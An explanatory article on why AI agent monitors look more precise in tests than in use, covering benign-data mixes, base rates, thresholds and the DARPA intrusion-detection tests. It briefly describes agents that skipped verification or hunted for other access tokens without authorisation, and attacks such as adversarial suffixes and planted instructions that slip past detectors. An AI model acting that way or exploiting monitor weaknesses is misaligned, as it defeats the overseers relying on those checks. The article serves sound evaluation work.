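# Realistic benign activity and the false-positive rates of AI agent monitors

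## What a monitor's false-positive rate measures

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools. It runs a shell command, edits a file or sends an email, reads the result, and picks its next step. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work this way on developers' own machines, where a bad command can delete files, leak a password or break a system that other people depend on. Developers therefore often run the agent with a monitor, a second system that reads what the agent does and flags or blocks whatever looks harmful. Some monitors are sets of fixed rules, but many recent ones are language models with written instructions about what to look for.

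A monitor can miss harmful work or flag harmless work. The false-positive rate (FPR) measures the second kind of error, as the share of harmless items that the monitor flags. Measuring it requires harmless work to run the monitor on, and in many tests that work is scarce, tidy or staged. As a result, a monitor can look more precise in the test than it will be in use.

### A build repair and its monitor

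Each tool call by an agent is an action. The full record of one run, with its instructions, actions and results, is a trajectory.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a failing build on her test machine. She allows it to use administrator rights, read the project's configuration, and ignore the internal package server's certificate, which expired last week. The agent installs a missing library with sudo, a command that runs another command with administrator rights. To find the server's address, it opens a configuration file that also contains an access key. The download then fails because of the expired certificate, so the agent runs it again with the certificate check turned off, and the build succeeds.

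Suppose a monitor scores each action for suspicion from 1 to 10, and gives the sudo command a 4, the file with the key a 6 and the retry a 7. The monitor flags any action that scores at or above a set threshold. At a threshold of 8, it flags nothing in the run. At 7 it flags the retry, and at 4 it flags all three actions. Every flag is wrong because the whole run is benign activity, meaning work that the user or operator authorised and that does no harm, even if it looks odd.

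The false positive is partly understandable, because the build repair looks much like real incidents that a monitor should block. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two from Anthropic's internal log. In one, a deployment command failed a preliminary check and the agent retried it with a flag that skips verification. In the other, an agent hit a login error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. Nobody had authorised either action, and Anthropic wants its monitor to block both. They differ from the build repair mostly in permission, which appears elsewhere in the trajectory. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark on this contrast by presenting the same operation with and without valid authorisation. Benign activity that shares surface features with harmful activity in this way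 is called a hard benign case.

### The four counts

Testing a monitor requires items already labelled harmful or benign. Counting how many of each the monitor flags and how many it doesn't gives four numbers. The counts below come from Kucukkurt and Elasky's *Releasing benign trajectories for MonitoringBench*. They took 550 attack trajectories from MonitoringBench, a collection of successful attacks by coding agents, and added 550 benign trajectories by the same model on the same tasks. The monitor is Qwen3.8 27B, one of six language models they tried.

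| | Monitor flags it | Monitor lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful trajectory | 473 (true positives) | 77 (false negatives) | 550 |
| Benign trajectory | 112 (false positives) | 438 (true negatives) | 550 |

Reading along the rows gives two rates. The true-positive rate (TPR), which many papers call recall, is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags. Here it is 473 of 550, or 86.0%. The FPR is 112 of 550, or 20.4%. It is also called the "false alarm rate". *AutoMonitor-Bench*, a 2026 test set for monitors, uses that term, as does Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), which argues that this rate is the limiting factor for a detector when attacks are rare.

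Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful, which the first column gives as 473 of 585, or 80.9%. It measures how often opening an alert is worth a reviewer's trouble. Precision depends on prevalence, the share of all items that are harmful, which the designers of this test set at one half. If only one trajectory in a hundred were harmful, the same TPR and FPR would give a precision of about 4%. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids F1, a popular summary score, because misuse, which is rare in the world, is common in a benchmark built to study it.

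A monitor can also have a low FPR but unimpressive precision in the same test. *SkillGate* (2026) compares tools that look for malicious "skill" files, which are add-on instructions for coding agents. One tool wrongly flagged only 11 of 1,500 benign files, an FPR of 0.73%. It had few false positives because it rarely flagged anything, and of the 38 files it did flag, 29% were benign.

### Per what, and with what consequence

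"An FPR of 1%" is an incomplete statement until someone adds the unit. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give a snapshot of OpenAI's own use of Codex that shows how much the unit matters. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, a restricted area where the agent may act freely, and no reviewer looked at them. A monitor reviewed the other 720 and denied 7. That is about 1% of reviewed actions and 0.07% of all actions. (The authors call neither figure an FPR, and some of the seven denials may well have been correct.)

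The same gap appears in *SWE-BENIGN* (2026), a set of 4,000 real tool calls from recorded Claude Code sessions. Fixed rules allow every file read and most edits inside the project folder, so only 2,110 of the calls reach the judging model. Dividing the number of blocked calls by 2,110 gives a rate 1.9 times as high as dividing it by 4,000. Either rate is valid, but one monitor's rate per action can't be meaningfully compared with another's rate per reviewed action.

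A monitor's false-positive rate is higher when measured per trajectory than per action. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.4% of actions and its errors are independent, about 9% of 24-action trajectories would contain at least one false flag. That is about the average length of the benign trajectories that Kucukkurt and Elasky collected. Errors probably cluster, since a monitor that wrongly flags one sudo command will tend to flag the next, and clustering would lower the figure somewhat, though it would still be well above 0.4%.

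A fairly high false-positive rate can be tolerable if a flag only puts a run in a queue for someone to read later. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports in its *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) that the best monitors caught around 80% to 90% of the bad runs at a false-positive rate of 5%. It considers that useful where people have time to check some false positives by hand. Because people can check only so many flags, the daily number of false alarms matters as much as the rate. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated the security team of a very large company and scored each detector by the attacks it found within a fixed daily limit on false alarms. Simple pattern-matching rules found 73% of the attacks while raising 4,640 false alarms a day, but 1% when limited to 100 a day.

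A false positive has a different effect when the monitor blocks actions before they run. Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code works in two stages, and the company defines its FPR as the share of benign actions blocked. The fast first stage flags 8.5% of benign actions, but a slower second stage checks the flagged actions, and 0.4% of benign actions remain blocked. A blocked agent gets the reason and tries another approach. The system stops and calls a human only after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic itself says the same 0.4% would be a serious nuisance on long tasks under a harsher rule, such as ending the session at the first denial. *SkillGate* distinguishes blocks from other flags by reporting a separate "block-grade" rate, which counts only the benign files that a tool grades severe enough to stop outright.

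Some blocks involve no judgement by the monitor. Jing and colleagues found that many of the blocked operations in their tests came from failed reviews, and that fixing the format of the monitor's output restored usable decisions. A system that blocks whenever its monitor fails to answer will produce false positives from such faults.

### Why better attacks cannot fix the number

The FPR uses only the bottom row of the table, which counts the benign trajectories. If Kucukkurt and Elasky had replaced their 550 attacks with subtler and more realistic ones, the monitor would have caught fewer than 473 of them, and the TPR and precision would have fallen. At the same threshold, it would still have flagged 112 of the 550 benign trajectories. So if those trajectories are a poor sample of what agents ordinarily do, improving the attacks will not correct the FPR.

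The damage also spreads to the TPR, by way of the threshold. A common procedure, which Pramod and colleagues write out formally, is to fix the tolerable share of false alarms first and then catch as much harm as possible within it. Their constraint is

P(t\* < ∞ | y = 0) ≤ α,

where t\* is the position of the first message that the monitor flags (infinite if it flags none), y = 0 means that the trajectory is benign, and α is the tolerated rate, 10% in their case. The attacks appear nowhere in it. Benign traces alone decide how low the threshold may go.

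If the benign set is filled with tidy runs that seldom score above 3, a threshold of 4 satisfies the constraint and catches a great many attacks, so the published result looks excellent. But at that threshold the same monitor flags all three actions in the build repair. The operator can accept the false alarms, or raise the threshold to 8 and miss every attack that scores between 4 and 7. The test therefore understated the FPR and overstated the TPR achievable with a tolerable number of false alarms.

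That loss can be large when the benign cases are hard. *Influence Is Not Authority*, a 2026 study of guardrails for tool-using agents, matched authorised actions with unauthorised ones across 24 base cases and tried every threshold. Avoiding all false positives meant missing 75.0% of the unauthorised actions with a Llama model as the scorer and 62.5% with a Gemma model. With only 24 cases, the exact percentages deserve little weight.

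Other researchers would put realistic attacks first. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that the field lacks examples of strategic deception that can be labeled with confidence, which are needed to check whether a detector works. Real examples of harm were also scarce at Anthropic, which had 10,000 real tool calls for measuring false positives but only 52 real harmful actions for measuring misses.

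### Sparse, sanitised and artefact-bearing data

Benign test data can be too scarce or too clean, or they can contain artifacts of the method used to produce them. It helps to distinguish these problems because collecting more data of the same kind fixes only the scarcity.

Data are sparse when there are too few items to estimate the rate precisely. *Parallax* (2026), which describes a security system for agents, tested it on 50 legitimate actions, such as installing packages and sending email. In its default configuration the system blocked none of them, and the paper reports a false-positive rate of 0%. But a system with a true rate of nearly 6% would also block none of 50 such actions one time in twenty. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) used 25 benign trajectories, all from one agent, in its study of monitoring, so one changed verdict moves the false-positive rate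 by four percentage points.

Sanitised data lack odd, messy or ambiguous cases, by design or by filtering. Kucukkurt and Elasky had a strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, grade their benign runs for suspicion using the grading prompt from MonitoringBench's own monitor, and they replaced the 12 of 550 that scored 7 or more. In nine of those, the agent had read a sensitive database key and either built it into its solution or used it where the task didn't require it. In the other three, it had installed software from unauthorised addresses. They reasoned, fairly, that a clumsy agent can do things that deserve a flag, and that calling such runs benign would count against good monitors. But a filter that works like a monitor removes the very runs that monitors flag. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly flagged 17 of the 550 runs in the final set, or 3.1%. If the 12 had stayed in, labelled benign, and it had flagged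 them all, the figure would have been at most 5.3%. That higher figure would be more accurate if the 12 runs were really authorised, but a suspicion score cannot establish that.

Filters unrelated to suspicion can also remove benign actions that a monitor is more likely to flag. The publisher of the sessions used in *SWE-BENIGN* had blanked out passwords and keys before release. *SWE-BENIGN* then dropped every action whose own input contained such a blank, about 2% of the total. These actions handle secrets and so warrant closer scrutiny. A limit on prompt length removed about another 2%, and *SWE-BENIGN* reports that the monitor blocked the removed actions more often than the kept ones, 2.227% against 1.195%. The effect on the overall rate is small because the cuts are small. Simulated data can be too clean even without a filter. Canale found that the people in his simulation were far more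 alike in their activity than those in any reference dataset, though his ranking of the detectors held when he made the simulated activity more varied.

Artefacts are traces of how someone generated the data, and a detector can use them to tell attacks from benign runs without relying on what the agent did. When Kucukkurt and Elasky compared their new benign runs with the older attacks, they noticed that every shell call in the benign runs named its input "command" and every one in the attacks named it "cmd", though the two work identically. A classifier trained on that data could have scored perfectly from that one word, so they rewrote the benign runs to match. Canale tested for such shortcuts by measuring how well identifiers alone, or timing alone, separated attacks from normal events, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Identifiers scored 0.50 and timing 0.63, against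 0.72 for the content of the events, so timing leaks a little information.

Computer security researchers named these problems years ago. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 30 papers from leading conferences and found sampling bias, meaning data that do not represent the real problem, clearly present in 60% of them. Spurious correlations, its term for the problem that artefacts cause, were clearly present in 20%. Artefacts usually make a detector look better than it is, but they can also make it look worse. In *SWE-BENIGN*, removing secrets left blanks that appear somewhere in the preceding context of 57.9% of the actions. Its makers have seen monitors reason about these blanks, which would not appear in a live session.

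## How the mix of benign work sets the false-positive rate

A monitor's false-positive rate depends on the benign work it checks. At a company where agents mostly edit files and run tests, few harmless actions look suspicious. The same monitor will have a higher false-positive rate at a company where agents are authorized to repair servers and delete old databases. A setting's benign mix is the kinds of benign activity that occur there and the share of each. A test with the wrong mix can misestimate the false-positive rate by a large factor even if every label is correct.

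### The rate as a weighted sum

Suppose a tester sorts benign actions into kinds. Let wₖ be the share of kind k among all benign actions, and fₖ the share of kind k that the monitor flags at its current threshold. Then

FPR = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ.

The flag rates f depend on the work, the monitor and the monitor's threshold, while the shares w depend only on what people ask their agents to do.

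Here is an invented example with two kinds of work. The monitor is the same in both columns, and so are its flag rates.

| | Flag rate | Share in use | Share in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work | 0.05% | 97% | 99.8% |
| Odd work | 15% | 3% | 0.2% |
| Resulting FPR | | 0.50% | 0.08% |

In use, odd work makes up 3% of the work but contributes 0.45 of the 0.50 percentage points of the FPR, or nine in ten false alarms. Eliminating every false alarm on routine work would therefore only lower the FPR to 0.45%. The test's FPR is about a sixth of the FPR in use because the test contains so little odd work.

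Real monitors can have flag rates even further apart than these. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) studies a detector for attacks that plant malicious notes in an agent's stored memory. The first version of the paper measured false positives on sessions with poisoned memory in which the defence held, rather than on ordinary use. A follow-up tested 13 models in 4,160 harmless sessions, in which the agent looked up meeting times or deadlines and sent a status email. The detector flagged 100% of the sessions in which the agent consulted its memory before sending and none of the others, so its FPR of 41.2% was the share of sessions with such a lookup. Adding 200 sessions in which the agent did not look anything up before sending lowered the FPR to 39.3%, with no change to the detector.

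Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, found a similar split in DonkeyRail, a guardrail that compares an agent's reply with the records it retrieved. DonkeyRail treats heavy overlap as a sign that a planted instruction is copying itself from agent to agent. Xiao gave GPT-6.1 Sol 192 legitimate email tasks, 48 of each of four kinds. The guardrail flagged none of the ordinary acknowledgements, 2 of the paraphrases, and all of the replies where the user had asked for a quotation or a reused template. The overall rate of 51% reflects the equal share Xiao gave each kind, so an office that seldom quotes old mail would see far fewer false alarms.

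Quoting an email seems ordinary to a person but can trigger a false positive, and the kinds of benign work that do so vary by monitor. Two of the scanners that *SkillGate* compared produced many false positives by matching security vocabulary in ordinary documentation. For those scanners, a page of advice on password safety is a hard benign case. A tester who sorts work only by what looks strange to developers may miss the kinds most likely to cause false positives.

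Medical researchers call this dependence a spectrum effect. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) defines it as a difference in a test's sensitivity or specificity between kinds of patients. Specificity is one minus the FPR. In the paper's data on 1,781 women who had a cervical smear, the smear's accuracy varied with age and study setting, among other things. A specificity measured in one clinic may not hold in others, and the same caution applies to a monitor's FPR.

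### The base-rate argument

A difference between 0.08% and 0.50% may look too small to matter. It matters because harmful actions are rarer still. Axelsson set out this reasoning for intrusion detection, the practice of watching a computer network for break-ins, by applying Bayes' theorem to alarms. If π is the prevalence of harmful items, then

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

When π is tiny, 1 − π is nearly one, so almost the full FPR counts against the monitor, while the TPR contributes very little.

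Axelsson imagined a small installation with a couple of dozen users that produces a million log records a day. It suffers two intrusions a day, each touching ten records, so 2 in every 100,000 records belong to an intrusion. A detector that catches every intrusion and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would have a precision of 66%, so a third of its alarms would be false. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, precision would fall to about 2%. Axelsson groups the records into 100,000 events a day, so that rate would produce 100 false alarms a day for at most two real intrusions.

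Axelsson doubted that anyone would keep reading alarms that were mostly false. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), a longer journal version, cites research on operators in power stations and paper mills. Most of them would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. He found no such experiments with security staff. His figure of two intrusions a day is also an assumption, which he says future work should replace with measurement. But even with twenty intrusions a day, the detector with a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a precision of only about 17%, so most of its alarms would still be false.

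The same arithmetic applies to the invented agent monitor. Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor's TPR is 80%. Among a million actions, it catches 80 of the 100 harmful ones. With the mix of benign actions in deployment, it also flags about 4,985 harmless actions, so its precision is about 1.6%. With the test mix, it would flag only about 799 harmless actions, and its precision would appear to be 9.1%. A reviewer relying on the test result would expect one real problem in every 11 alerts but find one in every 63.

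If the monitor caught only half as many harmful actions, precision in use would fall from 1.6% to 0.8%. The FPR would stay at 0.50%, and the reviewer would have almost as many alerts to read.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tests a detector of failed agent runs on airline and retail tasks. At an FPR of 10%, the detector caught 63.2% of failures. Precision was around 97% to 99%, but 144 of the 165 runs in the test had failed. The paper calculates that precision would be 25% if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did. These estimates correct for the high share of failures in the test, but they keep the FPR at 10%, so they don't account for a different mix of benign runs. If the FPR were higher on real work, precision would be even lower.

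### What a small sample can miss

Even a test that draws its benign work at random from real use will give a poor estimate if the sample is too small. Suppose a monitor raises no false alarms in 500 benign actions. The rule of three, a rule of thumb, puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the false-positive rate at 3 divided by the sample size, here 0.6%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for people who study drug side effects, recommends the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. A record of no false alarms in 500 actions is therefore consistent with both rates in the invented example, 0.08% in the test and 0.50% in use.

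The rule assumes that the actions are independent and come from the same mix of work as in actual use. It also applies separately to each kind of work. Xiao's guardrail flagged none of 48 ordinary acknowledgements, but like the clean record in *Parallax*, this result is still consistent with a false-positive rate of about 6%. If acknowledgements made up most of an office's mail, that uncertainty would leave the overall rate very uncertain, however carefully the rates for rarer tasks were estimated.

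Small samples can also miss a kind of work entirely. Suppose 0.5% of sessions involve restoring a database from a backup. A random sample of 100 sessions has a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of including none of them. A tester would need about 600 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one restoration, and a single restoration gives very little information about how often the monitor flags them.

When false positives come from a rare kind of session, small random samples usually give too low an FPR, even though the method is unbiased. Suppose a monitor flags only sessions with a restoration, and these make up 0.5% of all sessions. If many teams each tested it on 100 random sessions, about 61% of them would report a rate of 0%, about 30% would report 1%, and the remaining 9% would report 2% or more. The average over all the teams would be 0.5%, but a reader who sees only one published test is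 more likely than not to see an underestimate. A developer whose monitor scored zero also has little reason to test again.

Measuring a low rate accurately takes a lot of data. Suppose the true FPR is 0.1% and the tester wants to be within 0.03 percentage points of it with 95% confidence. The usual formula is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the rate and d the allowed error. It gives about 43,000 independent actions. That many actions would produce only about 43 false alarms, and chance alone would often move that count up or down by a dozen.

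But false flags probably cluster within a session, so actions from the same session are not independent. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard correction for data that come in groups, which is to multiply the sample size by

1 + ρ(m − 1),

where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between its members. With 50 actions per session and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45 and the tester needs about 147,000 actions, from some 2,900 sessions. The same guide reports that most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.20. At 0.20 the requirement would be about 460,000 actions. These correlations come from fields such as education and medicine, so anyone testing a monitor would do well to estimate the figure from their own sessions.

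The number of sessions therefore matters more than the number of actions when the actions within a session are alike. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* points out that if all the members of a group are identical, measuring more than one of them has no advantage. Ten thousand actions from 20 long sessions could be a worse sample than two thousand actions from 500 short ones.

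Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a related correction, clustered standard errors, for tests of language models, and warns that analysts who skip it will overstate their certainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) objects that confidence intervals based on such standard errors rely on an approximation that fails in small tests, including those with grouped questions, and favours Bayesian methods there. For example, when a test produces no false alarms, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the monitor never raises false alarms.

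### Why sanitised data stay wrong

A larger random sample will eventually include the database restorations unless someone has removed them from the data. In the invented example, a test with 0.2% odd work would give an FPR of about 0.08% even with a hundred million actions. Its confidence interval would be extremely narrow but would exclude the true FPR.

The size of the error follows from the weighted sum. Let vₖ be the share of kind k in the test and gₖ the monitor's flag rate for the test's examples of that kind. The test's FPR minus the FPR in use is

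Σ(vₖ − wₖ)fₖ + Σvₖ(gₖ − fₖ).

The left-hand sum is the error from having the wrong shares of each kind of work. In the example, the test's share of odd work is 2.8 percentage points too low, and the monitor flags odd work 14.95 points more often than routine work, so the test understates the FPR by 0.42 points. The right-hand sum is the error from using unusually tidy examples of a kind of work. For instance, a test might contain the right share of database restorations, but only ones in which every command worked the first time. If the monitor flags failed and repeated commands, the test would understate the FPR.

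If the mix of benign work in a test differs from the mix in deployment, a tester can correct the false-positive rate by reweighting the results, provided that the test has some examples of each kind of work and the tester knows each kind's share in deployment. Reweighting doesn't help if the examples themselves are tidier than real work.

Medical researchers have long known of the same error in studies that recruit patients and healthy controls separately. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that the controls tend to be the "healthiest of the healthy", which makes specificity look too high. The people doctors send for a scan often have another condition that resembles the disease. A monitor test has much the same fault if its benign examples are simple tasks that went smoothly.

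The easiest harmless runs to collect can be among the worst for measuring a monitor's false-positive rate. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39.4% to 57.9% of alarms were for safe trajectories across four pairings of a dataset with an agent monitor. Its method for finding these false alarms starts from a small set of trajectories known to be safe, which may come from routine runs that raised no alarm. The paper warns that these runs may not resemble the safe runs that the monitor wrongly flags. Measuring the same monitor's false-positive rate only on runs that raised no alarm would give zero by construction.

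### When a threshold moves to real work

Operators often choose the threshold from benign data, so the wrong mix of benign work also distorts the TPR. Suppose the operator of the invented monitor, which scores actions from 1 to 10, will tolerate an FPR of 0.1%. The table adds two higher thresholds to the example, also with invented figures.

| Threshold | Routine work flagged | Odd work flagged | TPR | FPR in the test | FPR in use |
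|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.05% | 15% | 80% | 0.08% | 0.50% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 8% | 65% | 0.04% | 0.26% |
| 8 | 0.01% | 3% | 45% | 0.02% | 0.10% |

Based on the test, the operator picks a threshold of 6 and expects to catch 80% of harmful actions. In use, the monitor raises five times as many false alarms as the operator wanted. To bring the false-positive rate back to 0.1%, the operator has to raise the threshold to 8, where the monitor catches 45% of harmful actions.

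Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *CyberCane*, measured this effect in phishing detection. They trained detectors on older public email and set thresholds for an FPR of 1%. On a recent collection of messages, the FPR was 20.2% to 22.9%. For a hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day, that would mean roughly 2,000 false alarms a day rather than 100. Even with a threshold above the score of every legitimate email in the validation set, the FPR on the recent messages was 8.9%.

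The detectors still distinguished phishing from legitimate mail well when Hakim and colleagues chose thresholds on the new mail. The original thresholds were wrong because the new legitimate mail scored differently from the old. To check whether new styles of attack were to blame, the researchers had language models rewrite the phishing emails and kept the same source of legitimate mail. No method's false-positive rate rose materially above its limit.

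Jailbreak detectors, which look for prompts meant to trick a model into breaking its rules, show the same pattern. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for a 5% FPR on Dolly, a set of curated instructions, and then measured the FPR on prompts from real users. For one detector, it ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% across four language models. Sample size alone does not explain the increase. The Dolly sample had only 200 prompts, but thresholds set on equally small samples of real prompts gave a lower FPR.

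Setting the threshold on real prompts brought the FPR close to 5%, but with Llama-2, the same detector's average detection rate over twelve families of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. A different detector, running on the Mistral model, had an FPR of only 2.6% on real prompts with the Dolly threshold, and its detection rate improved when Tehabsim and colleagues reset the threshold. In their tests, thresholds set on curated data usually produced too many false alarms, but a tester can't assume the error will go in that direction.

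Emails and chat prompts differ from agent actions, so these figures are better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how large its effect is in agent monitoring. In a small test with agents, Xiao chose a threshold at which the guardrail flagged none of 192 legitimate replies. At that threshold, it flagged 15 of 192 new legitimate replies from GPT-6 Luna (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from GPT-6.1 Sol (35.9%). The new threshold was higher than the default and also missed more attacks. Of 19 Luna outputs that passed a planted instruction on to later agents, the guardrail caught 11 at the default threshold and 1 at the new one.

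Xiao's two sets of legitimate replies had the same four kinds of task in equal shares and differed only in the wording of the requests and the format of the source records. The flag rates within each kind still changed, so matching the broad mix was not enough. A test of a coding agent could likewise include the right number of deployments and still mislead if they all used the same deployment tool.

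Some statistical methods guarantee an FPR below a chosen limit. Hakim and colleagues point out that the guarantee requires calibration data that are exchangeable with the data in use, which roughly means that shuffling the two together would change nothing that matters. Sanitised data don't meet this condition. *ConfGuard* (2026), which describes a monitor for agents that plan machine maintenance, shows the guarantee holding in simulation. When the calibration machines and the later machines came from the same population, the monitor wrongly escalated between 2.1% and 3.4% of cases on average, under a limit of 5%. On engine test data, the monitor met the target when calibrated on whole trajectories but not when calibrated on separate stretches of data.

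The usual remedy is to reset the threshold using work from the setting where the monitor will run. *SpecGuard* (2026), on detecting hidden triggers in language models, recommends this over training a new detector for every setting, because the detection signal still worked in its tests when the inputs changed. For organisations that have no labelled mail of their own, Hakim and colleagues offer a detector that scores an email mainly by its similarity to known phishing, so legitimate mail affects the threshold but never the score. The FPR under the same shift fell from 20% to 5.4%, which is still more than five times the limit.

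A reset threshold can also go out of date. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of recorded sessions with coding agents, is still being expanded because developers' use of these agents is changing rapidly. If developers hand over more server repairs and fewer small edits, the shares in the weighted sum change, and the FPR can rise without any change to the monitor.

### How much the attacks matter

The attacks in a test do not affect the FPR at a fixed threshold, but they can affect it by changing the threshold or the monitor. Some operators choose a threshold that catches a set share of attacks, say 80%. If realistic attacks score lower than the test attacks, the operator has to lower the threshold to keep catching 80%, which raises the FPR. Some monitors also use attack examples to score prompts. Several of the detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues studied compare each prompt with stored examples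 of harmful prompts, so changing those examples can also change the scores of harmless prompts.

The attacks matter more directly to precision, and here Axelsson somewhat overstates the case for false alarms. He notes that even quite a large difference in the detection rate hardly changes precision. In his example, lowering the TPR from 100% to 70% only lowers precision from 66% to 58%. But lowering it to 10% would bring precision down to about 17%. The relation is easier to see as odds:

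precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR.

Dividing the TPR by ten has the same effect on these odds as multiplying the FPR by ten. In practice, the FPR matters more when it is more likely to be wrong by a large factor. In the invented example, the wrong mix understates the FPR by a factor of about six. Weak test attacks would distort the precision estimate just as much if they produced a TPR of 80% when the real TPR was about 13%.

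A TPR can be just as wrong, because it is also a weighted sum, over kinds of attack. Tehabsim and colleagues found large differences between kinds. They gave one detector 850 harmful requests with an adversarial suffix, a string of text added to get past a model's defences. With Llama-2, the detector caught 11.2% of them. When they removed the suffix, it caught 93.5% of the same requests. A test with only the plain requests would have made the detector look excellent.

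An important difference between the two sums is that developers don't choose their ordinary work to trouble the monitor, so the average over a representative sample is the right guide to the number of false alarms. An attacker, however, can look for the kind of attack that the monitor misses most often and use nothing else, so a representative sample of past attacks may be a poor guide to the next one. This supports Smith, Chughtai and Nanda's emphasis on realistic examples of deception. It also means that an operator can't learn whether the monitor catches a capable attacker by recording more ordinary sessions.

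Precision also leaves out the harm from attacks that the monitor misses. So does the chance that all is well when no alarm sounds. With intrusions at 2 in 100,000, even a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99.998% on that measure. Axelsson finds that the chance is close to 100% whatever the detection rate, and sees no cause for concern. But if a single missed action could destroy a company's records, the operator needs to know the TPR, and needs realistic attacks to measure it.

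Benign data still affect that measurement through the threshold, sometimes drastically. Tehabsim and colleagues tested another set of suffix attacks on the same detector with Llama-2. The detector caught 11.4% of them at an FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. In that range, a modest error in the benign sample can determine whether the monitor catches most of these attacks.

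## Simulated network traffic in the DARPA intrusion-detection tests

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested intrusion detection systems that several groups were building with funding from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The laboratory launched its own attacks and simulated weeks of ordinary network traffic. Other researchers later found that the simulated traffic was much tidier than real traffic, and that some detectors did far better on it than they would have on a real network. This is the best-documented earlier case of the problem that testers of agent monitors now face.

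### A fictional Air Force base

Cunningham, Lippmann and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems without Attacking your Friends* why the laboratory chose a simulation. Recording a working base while attacking it would have given real data, but no base director wants the network attacked. The recordings would also have exposed passwords, private email and the layout of the network, and nobody could have been certain that the "normal" traffic contained no attacks by outsiders. Another option was to remove the private information from recorded traffic and insert attacks afterwards. That would have meant checking an enormous number of emails and file transfers, and the insertion might have left artefacts. Because the laboratory simulated the traffic on an isolated network, it could give the data to anyone and knew which sessions were attacks. It also hoped to avoid artefacts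 this way, but the simulated data still contained them.

The team first recorded which network services people used at a local Air Force base and how much they used them. It then built a fictional base called Eyrie and wrote software to simulate its staff. Simulated managers answered email, secretaries wrote memos, and programmers wrote and compiled code. A modified version of Linux made a few machines look like thousands. According to Lippmann, Fried and colleagues in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, the team generated some emails from the word-pair statistics of about 10,000 real messages, took others from public mailing lists, and copied pages from thousands of real websites. People did the tasks that were too complex to script, such as upgrading software.

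The attacks ran on the same network while the simulated staff worked, so a single recording captured both. The 1998 test contained more than 300 attacks of 38 types, and the 1999 test contained more than 200 attacks of 58 types. In 1999 the team launched most attacks from a separate machine that could use different network addresses. The team recorded the traffic to and from that machine, which made it easy to identify the packets (the small units in which networks carry data) that belonged to an attack.

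Eight research groups entered 18 systems in the 1999 test. The groups tuned their systems on three weeks of training data, then ran them on two weeks of unlabelled data. An alert counted as a detection if it named the right target machine and fell within a minute of an attack on it. Any other alert was a false alarm. The laboratory compared the systems at a limit of 10 false alarms a day, or 100 over the ten days of test data.

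*The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues) reports mixed results for detection and very good results for false alarms. On average, the best system for each category of attack caught 72% of familiar, undisguised attacks but only 19% of new ones. Apart from some anomaly detectors, which learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it, almost every system reached its highest detection rate at 10 false alarms a day or fewer. That rate looked comfortably low, because the laboratory had said after the 1998 test that hundreds of false alarms a day would make a system almost unusable.

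### McHugh's critique

In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, a long critique published in November 2000, McHugh mainly criticized the false-alarm figures. He argued that because false alarms come only from background traffic, the evaluators had to show that a detector would behave similarly on simulated and real traffic. He found no published analysis or experiment that showed this. The documented similarities he found were in features such as the words in emails and how often people used each Unix command. Simulated traffic can match a real base's traffic in those respects and still lack whatever triggers a detector.

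The simulated traffic seemed to lack "crud", the malformed or odd-looking but legitimate traffic that is common on real networks. For example, badly written network software on ordinary PCs can produce sudden storms of packets that look exactly like a deliberate attempt to flood a machine. Some packets arrive in fragments despite carrying an instruction not to fragment them. McHugh found no sign that the evaluators had considered including such packets.

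The simulated traffic also seemed to lack harmless probes. Computers routinely check whether another machine offers a service, and an attacker's first reconnaissance looks much the same. Operators often set their systems to ignore short scans because they are so common and few lead to anything worse. In a test where every scan is an attack, a detector that flags all scans does well, but on a real network it would overwhelm the operator with alerts. These probes are hard benign cases, as is an agent's authorised use of administrator rights.

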